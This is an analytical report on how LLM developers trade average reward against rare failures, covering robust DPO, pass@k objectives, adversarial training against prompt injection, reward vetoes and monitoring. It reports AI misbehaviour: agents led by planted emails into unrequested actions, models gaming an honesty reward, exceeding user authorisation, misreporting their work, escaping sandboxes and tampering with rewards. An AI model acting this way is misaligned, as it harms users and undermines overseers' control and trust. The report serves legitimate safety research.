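Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by one reward model, then evaluated them on different reward objectives. They report that both robust versions of DPO consistently beat standard DPO when the objective changed. Their theoretical bound on the error in the learned parameters falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The KL version gives more weight to high-loss pairs, while Dr. DPO gives them less. Under the KL version, wrongly labeled pairs can therefore gain weight as if they reflected a minority's preferences.

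Grouping the comparisons can reduce this risk. Xu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that computes a separate DPO loss for each group's preferences and trains on the weighting that makes the combined loss highest. Another method from that year, by Chakraborty and colleagues, infers the groups from the data, learns a reward function for each, and uses a max-min objective over them. A few mislabelled comparisons then can't receive all the weight on their own, but the developer has to choose the groups or infer them.

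### Training for the best of several attempts

A developer can also train a model to succeed at least once in $k$ attempts. If the pass rate on a prompt is $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the weight on the gradient of the pass rate is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k = 8$, the weight is 3.8 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.06 at 0.5. This objective is risk-seeking over responses, because one success is enough even if the other seven responses fail, but it gives the most weight to the prompts where the model does worst.

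Several such methods stop learning from a prompt too early. With 16 rollouts and $k = 8$, once nine rollouts are correct, every possible set of eight contains a success, so the prompt provides no more signal. Jiang and colleagues avoid this cut-off with the exponential objective. Write $\kappa$ for the taste for risk. Their advantage for a rollout with reward $r_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{e^{\kappa r_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{\kappa r_j}} - 1\right)$$

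Setting $\kappa = 2$ gives rare successes more weight and rare failures less than they have when the advantage is the reward minus the mean. A single success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of 2.14 instead of 0.94, and a single failure among 16 has −0.43 instead of −0.94. The method needs no extra rollouts because it changes only how the advantage is calculated.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and three best-of-$k$ training methods, one each from Walder and Karkhanis, Mahdavi and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues. The table gives average percentages over six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5-Math models trained on the same data.

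| Method | 1.5B, one attempt | 1.5B, best of 32 | 7B, one attempt | 7B, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.4 | 37.5 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | 16.7 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4 | 42.3 | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20.9 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 49.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 21.3 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 48.3 |

For the 7B model, the exponential objective gave the best single-attempt accuracy, while the methods by Mahdavi and Chen did better over 32 attempts. Single-attempt accuracy averaged about 2 points above GRPO's across three of the five models that Jiang and colleagues tested. With hundreds of attempts per problem, their Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models still solved no more problems than the untrained versions.

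The improvement came with more failures on easy problems. Compared with GRPO, 8% of prompts went from no correct answers to a success rate of up to 40%, while 3% moved the other way. But another 3% went from always correct to sometimes wrong, while 1% went from sometimes wrong to always correct. A mathematician who can check many attempts would welcome this change, but someone who asks a routine question once might not, because the new failures are on problems that the GRPO model always solved.

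Ren and colleagues recommend risk aversion and Jiang and colleagues recommend risk seeking, although both want more effort on hard problems and more varied answers. They differ mostly in where they apply the risk measure. Jiang and colleagues apply it to the responses to a single prompt, where risk seeking favours hard prompts. Ren and colleagues apply it to scores across questions, where they expect risk aversion to favour hard questions. When Ren and colleagues reversed their objective to favour high scores, variety fell sharply and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose only from 52% to 54%, compared with 56% for the risk-averse version. That experiment provides little evidence about Jiang and colleagues' form of risk seeking, because it grouped questions into random bundles, which hide the difficulty of individual questions.

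### Uptake and scale

Exploration favours risk seeking because a rare success on a hard problem produces an answer the model can learn to repeat. Another failure only rules out one of many wrong answers. When a program can check answers, users can also benefit directly from several attempts. An assistant that gives medical advice has no such checker, and its user sees only one answer.

Research interest seems to have followed these incentives. Jiang and colleagues compare their method with four earlier ones for best-of-$k$ training, while Liu and colleagues build on a single earlier risk-averse method for language models, by Chaudhary and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues cite the same method as the closest to their setting. These few papers are evidence about research rather than use in products.

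Staff at AI developers have worked on both lines of research. Jiang and his co-lead author did their work at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, and two of Xu's co-authors are at Google DeepMind, but these affiliations don't show that either company trains its products this way. When training Kimi K1.5, a released model, Moonshot AI sampled problems with low success rates more often, which is close to the best-of-$k$ idea but doesn't use a risk measure.

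All the experiments in this table used openly available models.

| Work | Outcomes that get extra weight | Largest model | Main evidence on the targeted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Worst responses | 8B | CVaR under the task's reward or cost model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Worst responses | 1B | Share of responses below a reward threshold |
| Ren and colleagues | Worst bundles of answers | 3B | Lower tail of training rewards |
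| Mandal and colleagues | Highest-loss prompts and comparisons | 7B | Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets |
| Xu and colleagues | Least favourable preference data | 8B | Scores on other reward objectives |
| Jiang and colleagues | Best responses | 8B | Success within 32 attempts |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is more than 100 times larger than any of these models, and Cohere's Command A, which was trained with a min-max preference loss, is about 14 times larger. The tasks in these experiments were also shorter. Ren and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per answer, while the terminal agents trained by Ivison and colleagues could use 65,536.

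It is hard to predict how well tail methods would work at that scale. Zhao and colleagues expect a better starting model to make their search harder, because it produces fewer bad responses for the second model to learn from. But a company with hundreds of millions of users has much more to gain from removing a one-in-a-million failure than a laboratory testing a small model on 10,000 responses does.

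These studies come closest to replication when researchers rerun an earlier method as a baseline. Liu and colleagues reran Chaudhary and colleagues' method, and their results support the claim that CVaR training improves the tail. When Jiang and colleagues reran Walder and Karkhanis's method, it did worse than GRPO on both measures. They attribute this to the method's advantages, which are always positive and made the model's answers lose variety quickly. Both groups were proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune the older one carefully.

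## How deployed systems are trained and guarded against rare failures

Developers of deployed systems more often change the training inputs than use a tail objective, which changes how much each outcome counts. In adversarial training, an attacker searches for prompts or documents that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model to handle them. The loss can remain an average because the attacker has already selected bad cases.

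### Adversarial training as an approximate worst case

The best-documented use is against prompt injection. Let $x$ be a user's request with its context, and let $a$ be text that an attacker plants in an email or web page. The reward $r$ is 1 if the model carries out the request and ignores the planted text, and 0 otherwise. A developer who wanted protection against the worst attack in a set $\mathcal{A}$ would solve

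$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,a)}[\,r(x,y)\,]\Big]$$

This objective passes the test for explicit robustness, but the developer can't try every possible text, so they run a search that returns some attack $\hat a(x)$ and train the model on that. The reward under $\hat a(x)$ is never lower than the reward under the worst attack, so the developer is maximising an upper bound on the worst-case reward. If the search is weak, the bound is loose and the model can look safe when it isn't.

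The bound also goes out of date, because the search finds weaknesses in one version of the model and training then changes it. To stay close to the min-max problem, the developer has to search again after each round of training and keep some of the old attacks in the data, or the model might lose its resistance to them.

### Google's defence of Gemini

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how it built the data:

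1. Google generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information.
2. Automated attackers wrote texts that made the model leak the information, and Google planted them in the conversations.
3. For each successful attack, Google added a warning to the prompt and let the model answer again. It kept the answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the attack.

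Google fine-tuned the model on these answers and also applied reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared answers. The fine-tuning loss is an ordinary average over harsher prompts, so it is not an explicit robust objective.

The researchers then attacked Gemini 2.5 and the undefended Gemini 2.0 with three automated methods. TAP and Actor Critic write and refine natural language, while Beam Search assembles strings of unusual tokens. In each test the attacker tried to obtain a passport number. The adversarial training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

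| Tool | Attacker | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop is 47 percentage points, but only 29 without Beam Search. In the calendar rows, a developer who tested only with Beam Search would have measured perfect resistance, even though TAP still succeeded almost every time.

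These attackers were adaptive: they refined their texts against the model under test. Google had first run a static test of 1,799 prompts, with planted texts taken from attacks on Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one, even though the adversarial training data didn't include the tools used in this test. Google says it would have overestimated the model's robustness if it had run only the static test.

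Adaptive searches can fail too. Google tested each of eight defences for Gemini 2.0 against three attackers. In 8 of the 24 combinations, texts optimised against the undefended model worked better on the defended model than texts optimised against the defended model itself. An ideal attacker would never do worse by adapting, because it could reuse the old texts, so the search must have missed stronger attacks in those cases.

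The success rates in the table also understate the worst case because Google's attacker has to choose one text for all conversations without seeing them. If one text works on half of the conversations and a second text works on the other half, the measured rate is 50%, although an attacker who knew the conversation would always succeed. In the formula, Google's attacker takes the minimum outside the average over $x$, which makes the problem easier for the model.

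Google used the same three attack methods to build the training data and to test the result, so the experiment can't measure protection against other kinds of attack. Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in much more than adversarial training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The researchers had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they suspect that this limited the gains against TAP and Actor Critic. If they are right, adversarial training helped more than the gains in the table indicate.

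Google reports no unacceptable loss of general ability and cites Gemini 2.5 Flash's strong score on a public leaderboard, but a newer model could score well despite a small loss.

### OpenAI's repeated search

OpenAI repeats its search for attacks as its model changes. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against its browser agent. The attacker proposes a text to plant, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the text several times before finalizing it. It has an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see the agent's reasoning.

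In one attack this method found, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that human testers had missed. This is good evidence that the search adds to human testing, but it doesn't show how many of the strategies human testers find are missed by the attacker.

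OpenAI continually trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". This is closer to the min-max problem than training on Google's fixed dataset is. OpenAI doesn't say how strongly it prioritizes these attacks, so the objective remains unclassified. Training only on the most successful attack would be a worst-case objective, while sampling failures slightly more often would resemble Moonshot AI's treatment of hard problems in Kimi K1.5. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, and OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

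Users are sometimes the first to find a model's failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into adversarial evaluations. It found that better results on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. However, rare failures can take a long time to appear in ordinary use.

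### Rewards that switch to safety below a threshold

Some developers build a veto into the reward. Meta published a clear example in its 2023 report on Llama 2, which had one reward model for safety, $R_s$, and one for helpfulness, $R_h$. The combined reward was

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a response to an ordinary prompt scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety. An equal average would give it a reward of 0.525, but Meta's rule gives it 0.10 because its safety score is below the cut-off of 0.15, so helpfulness can't make up for the danger. If the safety score rises to 0.20, the reward jumps to 0.95. The rule therefore depends on how accurately the safety model scores responses. On Meta's test data, the 0.15 cut-off caught 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses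 it flagged were unsafe.

Meta's safety rule, like Microsoft's, works only within each response and doesn't count as an explicit robust objective. Before the update, Meta also applied the logit, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, which stretches very low and very high scores alike, so it doesn't make the rule risk-averse overall.

### Safeguards outside the model

Developers also guard against failures that remain after training. The released Claude models run with classifiers that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited cyber activity, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI monitors tool use in training and in internal deployments with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring uses about 20% as much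 compute as the inference it monitors. A safeguard can reduce an attack's success more than adversarial training does. In Google's calendar test, a warning in the prompt cut the TAP attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. The rate was 94.6% on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 without the warning and 6.2% with it. Google cautions that the warning probably works better in this simple test than against more complex attacks, and that it could stop users from sharing their own data when they want to.

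### What deployed behaviour can show about a hidden objective

Because of these layers, a test of a public product measures the whole system. A low failure rate could come from a robust loss, adversarial data, a veto in the reward, an instruction in the prompt or a filter, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

The startup Gray Swan has published independent measurements of how often prompt-injection attacks compromise current models, reported by TechCrunch and repeated in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Across 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. If these rates are averages over the attacks, even a low rate could include one attack that works much more often. For example, a model would average 2.3% if 14 attacks never worked and one worked 34.5% of the time.

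Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of trials across 25 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8%. OpenAI says it penalises cheating in training, but the low rate would be as consistent with a risk-averse objective as it is with that penalty.

The pattern of failures is slightly more informative about the training objective than the overall rate is. A worst-group objective over attack types keeps shifting weight to the most successful attack, so the hardest attacks should end up with similar success rates unless one of them resists all further training. Training on the average can leave those rates far apart. Gemini 2.5's attack success rates for the email tool range from 4.2% to 53.6%, which is compatible with the averaged fine-tuning that Google describes. But a worst-group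 objective could produce the same range if TAP is much harder to resist than the other attacks. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training runs that differ only in the objective, which only the developer can produce.

### The choice of what to train on

A developer can also prevent failures by removing the environments that teach them. This is often safer than penalising the failure. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$ and earns 1. A cheat always passes the tests, but a monitor catches it with probability $d$ and replaces the reward with $-c$. Honesty pays more on average only if

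$$c > \frac{1-d-p}{d}$$

With $p=0.05$ and a monitor that catches half of all cheats, a penalty of just over 0.9 is enough. If the monitor catches one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed 8.5. The model may also learn to evade the monitor, which lowers $d$ further. Removing the environment avoids the problem, but only if the developer can recognise that it is faulty.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers that gamed a reward for honesty. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments had stayed in training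 too long because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It told reporters that the pause gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The pause was therefore mainly for containment, whereas the April freeze dealt with faulty tasks and rewards. By 31 August, most of the training had resumed.

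To find out how much harm faulty environments can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several released Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much a few bad environments would contribute in a normal training mixture, where they would be less concentrated.

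The result also adds to the problem of broken tasks under a worst-group objective. When an environment has no honest solution, a model can raise its score only by cheating. Anthropic removes or repairs these environments, and it now uses an impossible task as a test instead. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave it no warning of misalignment this severe.

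In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Anthropic, following the UK AI Safety Institute, defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include cleaning training data, penalising attempts to hack the environment, and hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

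Testing alone can't support a strong safety case against rare failures. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, so getting that limit down to one in a million takes about three million tests. Developers therefore also rely on containment. If a model attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, and the monitor and the sandbox each miss one attempt in 100, harm follows once in ten million runs. This assumes the two safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful when the same capable model is trying to get past both.

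OpenAI paused its frontier training in September after a research model briefly reached the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release.

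This kind of review can block a whole model, however well it performs on average. The main example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes exceeded what users had authorised, according to the Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Blocking a model doesn't change the training loss, and it affects later training only through what the developer does next. OpenAI hoped to run more reinforcement learning on Astra's base model.

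## Why developers maximise average reward

Developers seldom explain why they maximise average reward. None of the model reports, system cards and interviews discussed so far gives a reason for rejecting CVaR, a worst-group objective or any other tail objective, although a developer may have given one elsewhere. Academic papers also treat the average as the default. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), for example, gives expected reward as the usual objective for language models without arguing for it. We therefore have to infer developers' reasons from what they do and what they say about related choices.

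### What practitioners say about their recipes

Lambert and Timbers discussed training recipes at length in their June 2026 Interconnects conversation without mentioning tail objectives. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), the slides for the conversation, describes reinforcement learning as having become "expensive and conflict-prone". The conflict is the see-saw effect, in which improving a model in one domain makes it worse in another. Training separate specialist models reduces this effect and lets different teams work in parallel.

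Lambert thinks a company's organisation strongly shapes its recipe, although this is never explicit in papers. For example, Nvidia developed the teachers and the student for Nemotron 3 Ultra in parallel, with different training pipelines, and straightforward distillation then gave poor results. Timbers praises Microsoft's "conservative recipe" for MAI-Thinking-1 because he has seen recipes collapse when a team changed too much at once.

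Some training choices may have no firm basis. Timbers points out that during training, the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 teams both change the sampling temperature, which controls how random the rollouts are. One recommends starting high and the other low.

These reasons were given for using recipes that teams can divide up and change gradually, and applying them to tail objectives is an inference. Lambert also says that laboratories guard their compute decisions because these show where they expect progress. They may keep quiet about objectives for the same reason.

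### The case for consistency

The main argument against averaging is that agents increasingly work without supervision. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a person who reviews a coding assistant's work can catch its mistakes before they take effect. No one does this for an unattended agent. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

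The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If $p_x$ is the pass rate on task $x$ and the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_x^k\big]$$

An agent with a 90% pass rate has a 43% chance of succeeding on all of eight independent attempts and a 12% chance of succeeding on all of twenty. Its pass@8, which needs only one success in eight attempts, is almost exactly 100%. To succeed eight times in a row with 90% probability, an agent needs a pass rate of about 98.7%.

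Suppose an update could raise one task's pass rate from 90% to 99%, or another's from 10% to 19%. Average reward would rise by the same amount either way. But if a customer runs the first task eight times, the chance that every run succeeds (pass^8) would rise from 43% to 92%, while the second task would still be too unreliable to run unattended. Maximising pass^8 would favour improving the first task, because it weights each prompt by $8p^7$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This weight is 3.8 at a pass rate of 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.5.

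However, a model can have a high pass^k and still fail its weakest tasks. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the other 10% has a pass^8 of 90%. The second model is more predictable, but it is no use for that 10%.

Maximising average reward also produces some consistency. If an agent must complete 200 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. A reward given only for completing the task therefore penalises failure at any step, so training on longer tasks can make a model more reliable without a change to the objective.

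### Agent reliability in 2026

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and programs checked the final state of the databases.

| Model | Average pass rate | All 20 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
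| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 22.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average success rate, but Astra solves more than twice as many tasks on every attempt. On the remaining tasks, Astra succeeds in about 21% of attempts and Kimi K3 in about 48%. This doesn't show that OpenAI trains for consistency, because ordinary reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, which can produce more tasks that it always solves and more that it nearly always fails.

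The gap also appears in other kinds of work. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores are two to three times lower when agents must succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best pass^3 of 78.8% on 17 engineering tasks, by Claude Opus 5 with the OpenHands software. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but passed only half of them on every repeat. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests open-ended research, the agent rarely succeeded at all, beating the supplied baseline in only one of 15 runs.

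Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability, despite much larger gains in accuracy. Calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches its success rate) and compliance with safety rules improved noticeably, but consistency improved little. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each.

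Their consistency score for a task with pass rate $p$ is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 0.64 when $p$ is either 0.9 or 0.1. The score measures predictability separately from ability, so a developer who trained on it alone would reward reliable failure as much as reliable success.

A better training signal is available. *ViRA* (2026) tests an earlier method, ConsistRoll, which adds a bonus to GRPO when a model answers correctly on two versions of an image. With $c_1$ and $c_2$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward for the first answer is

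$$r_1 = c_1 + 0.5\,c_1c_2$$

If both versions have a pass rate of $p$, the expected reward is $p + p^2/2$, where $p^2$ is pass^2. The product $c_1c_2$ is also the lower of the two scores, so the formula gives extra weight to the worse answer and meets the test for explicit robust objectives. But this is a research method, and none of the developers' reports discussed so far describes a similar bonus.

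Even Li and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, trained their model to maximise average reward. Using GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward, they raised Qwen3.8-27B's average pass rate from 51.70% to 60.78%. Before training, they excluded tasks that the model probably already solved at least 90% of the time, although pass^k depends heavily on eliminating the remaining failures on such tasks.

### Six explanations and their predictions

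The table ranks six explanations by the evidence for them, with the strongest first. More than one can be true.

| Rank | Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and safeguards handle rare failures | Developers respond to rare failures by changing data, environments or monitors, not the loss |
| 2 | Simple losses scale across teams and hardware | Developers adopt new losses that fit their existing code and division of labour |
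| 3 | Benchmarks and customers reward averages | Published scores are averages, and consistency lags behind accuracy |
| 4 | Pessimism costs helpfulness and exploration | Risk aversion lowers average scores, and researchers who leave the average favour risk seeking |
| 5 | Tail objectives waste samples | Developers avoid discarding rollouts but accept risk measures that use them all |
| 6 | Checked 0-or-1 rewards leave little to gain | Developers use tail objectives mainly where rewards are graded |

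### Data and safeguards

This explanation ranks first because developers' own documents describe the actions it predicts. OpenAI trained its browser agent on newly discovered attacks, Anthropic repaired or removed faulty environments, and both companies added monitoring. Rabanser and colleagues found that safety compliance improved, which is consistent with targeted work of this kind, though they can only infer that developers trained for it.

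Developers can also use software outside the model to make an agent more consistent. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that turns a successful procedure into reusable code, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again. When three successes were required instead of one, the system's average score fell by 3.4 points, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary agent. The code was also at least 15 times cheaper to run, not counting the cost of creating it.

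The weakness of this explanation is that safeguards block forbidden actions better than they detect ordinary mistakes. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database, so a monitor that looked only for error messages would miss them. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common safety violation in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests.

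No developer quoted so far says it kept an average objective because its safeguards were sufficient. It could also be that developers need so many safeguards because they train on averages, which leaves rare failures behind.

### Teams and hardware

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation is good evidence that developers will adopt a new loss when it fits their systems. Timbers says the method needs only some changes to the part of an existing reinforcement learning set-up that updates the model. It also lets each team improve its own specialist.

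A worst-group objective is harder to divide this way. The weight on programming, for example, would depend on how well the model was doing at law and mathematics, so the programming team couldn't tune its training separately. This is a plausible reason to avoid such objectives, but neither Lambert nor Timbers gives it.

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation. In course notes, Lambert says that industry post-training has "a shocking number of stages", so developers accept complexity when they expect a benefit. Some risk-sensitive losses, such as Dr. DPO and the exponential objective of Jiang and colleagues, are also very simple to add. If simplicity were decisive, we would expect these methods to appear in more model reports.

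### Benchmarks and customers

Evaluation practice favours averages. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that most researchers run an agent once per task and report the share of successes. One run can't show whether the agent would succeed again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds the same emphasis in tests of agents that operate a computer. Rabanser and colleagues call average success "a clean optimization target". Consistency has improved slowly, as we would expect if developers optimise for average success.

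However, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench has included a measure of consistency, pass^k, since 2024, and consistency has still improved little. This could be because consistency is hard to improve rather than because developers have neglected it.

The evidence about customers is weaker. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Customers may still choose models by average scores because those are the scores they can compare. Imperfect coding assistants have also succeeded commercially because people review their output. If this explanation is right, developers will probably start training for consistency as more customers run agents unattended and ask for pass^k scores.

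### Helpfulness and exploration

Researchers who train for something other than average reward often do so to favour good outcomes. *RSPO* (2025) argues that a policy trained on average reward may explore too few risky but potentially excellent responses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a growing line of work that trains directly for pass@k. This fits the claim that developers value exploration, but it is evidence of research priorities rather than of companies' reasons for using averages.

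Training on an objective other than average reward can lower average performance, even when that objective is risk-seeking. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes this to conflicts between prompts. Suppose an update raises the pass rate on a hard prompt from 10% to 12% but lowers it on an easy one from 80% to 77%. Average pass@8 rises from about 78% to 82%, because the model still almost always solves the easy prompt within eight attempts. But the average pass rate falls from 45% to 44.5%.

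But the cost isn't inevitable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method, MaxRL, consistently beats plain policy gradient on pass@1, the measure that policy gradient optimises directly. Maximum likelihood training maximises the logarithm of the pass rate, which we can write as

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, so the objective combines pass@k for every $k$. It is also risk-averse across prompts, as the earlier comparison of prompt weights showed. Some risk aversion can therefore improve the average when training is imperfect.

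Ren and colleagues also report gains on both pass@1 and pass@k from a risk-averse method. They argue that weighting low-reward answers more heavily makes the model less overconfident and its search more varied. MaxRL is the better counterexample, because Ren and colleagues use random bundles of questions, which makes it unclear whether risk aversion caused their gains. Neither result shows whether pessimism would make an assistant refuse too many ordinary requests.

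### Wasted samples

CVaR discards most rollouts, so it needs more samples, and reinforcement learning already takes a lot of compute. That is a good reason to avoid CVaR in particular. Training directly for pass^8 has a similar problem, because at a pass rate of 0.5, all eight rollouts succeed in only about one group in 256.

But developers already discard rollouts when they expect that to improve training. Microsoft filters prompts by pass rate after generating trial rollouts, and Li and colleagues replaced groups in which every rollout had the same reward. The entropic measure uses every rollout, yet the model reports don't mention it either. Waste may explain why developers avoid CVaR, but not why they avoid risk-sensitive objectives in general.

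### Checked 0-or-1 rewards

The theory behind this explanation is sound, but it applies only to 0-or-1 rewards. With these rewards, only the pass rate matters, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another function of it to the plain average. A developer who trains mainly on mathematics and code might reasonably conclude that a risk measure would add little.

MaxRL counts against that conclusion, because it changes only the function of the pass rate and still gets different results. The explanation also predicts that tail objectives are more common in training for general conversation, where reward models give graded scores. Cohere's min-max loss for preference data fits, but Microsoft and Zhipu AI use averages for conversation as well as for mathematics.
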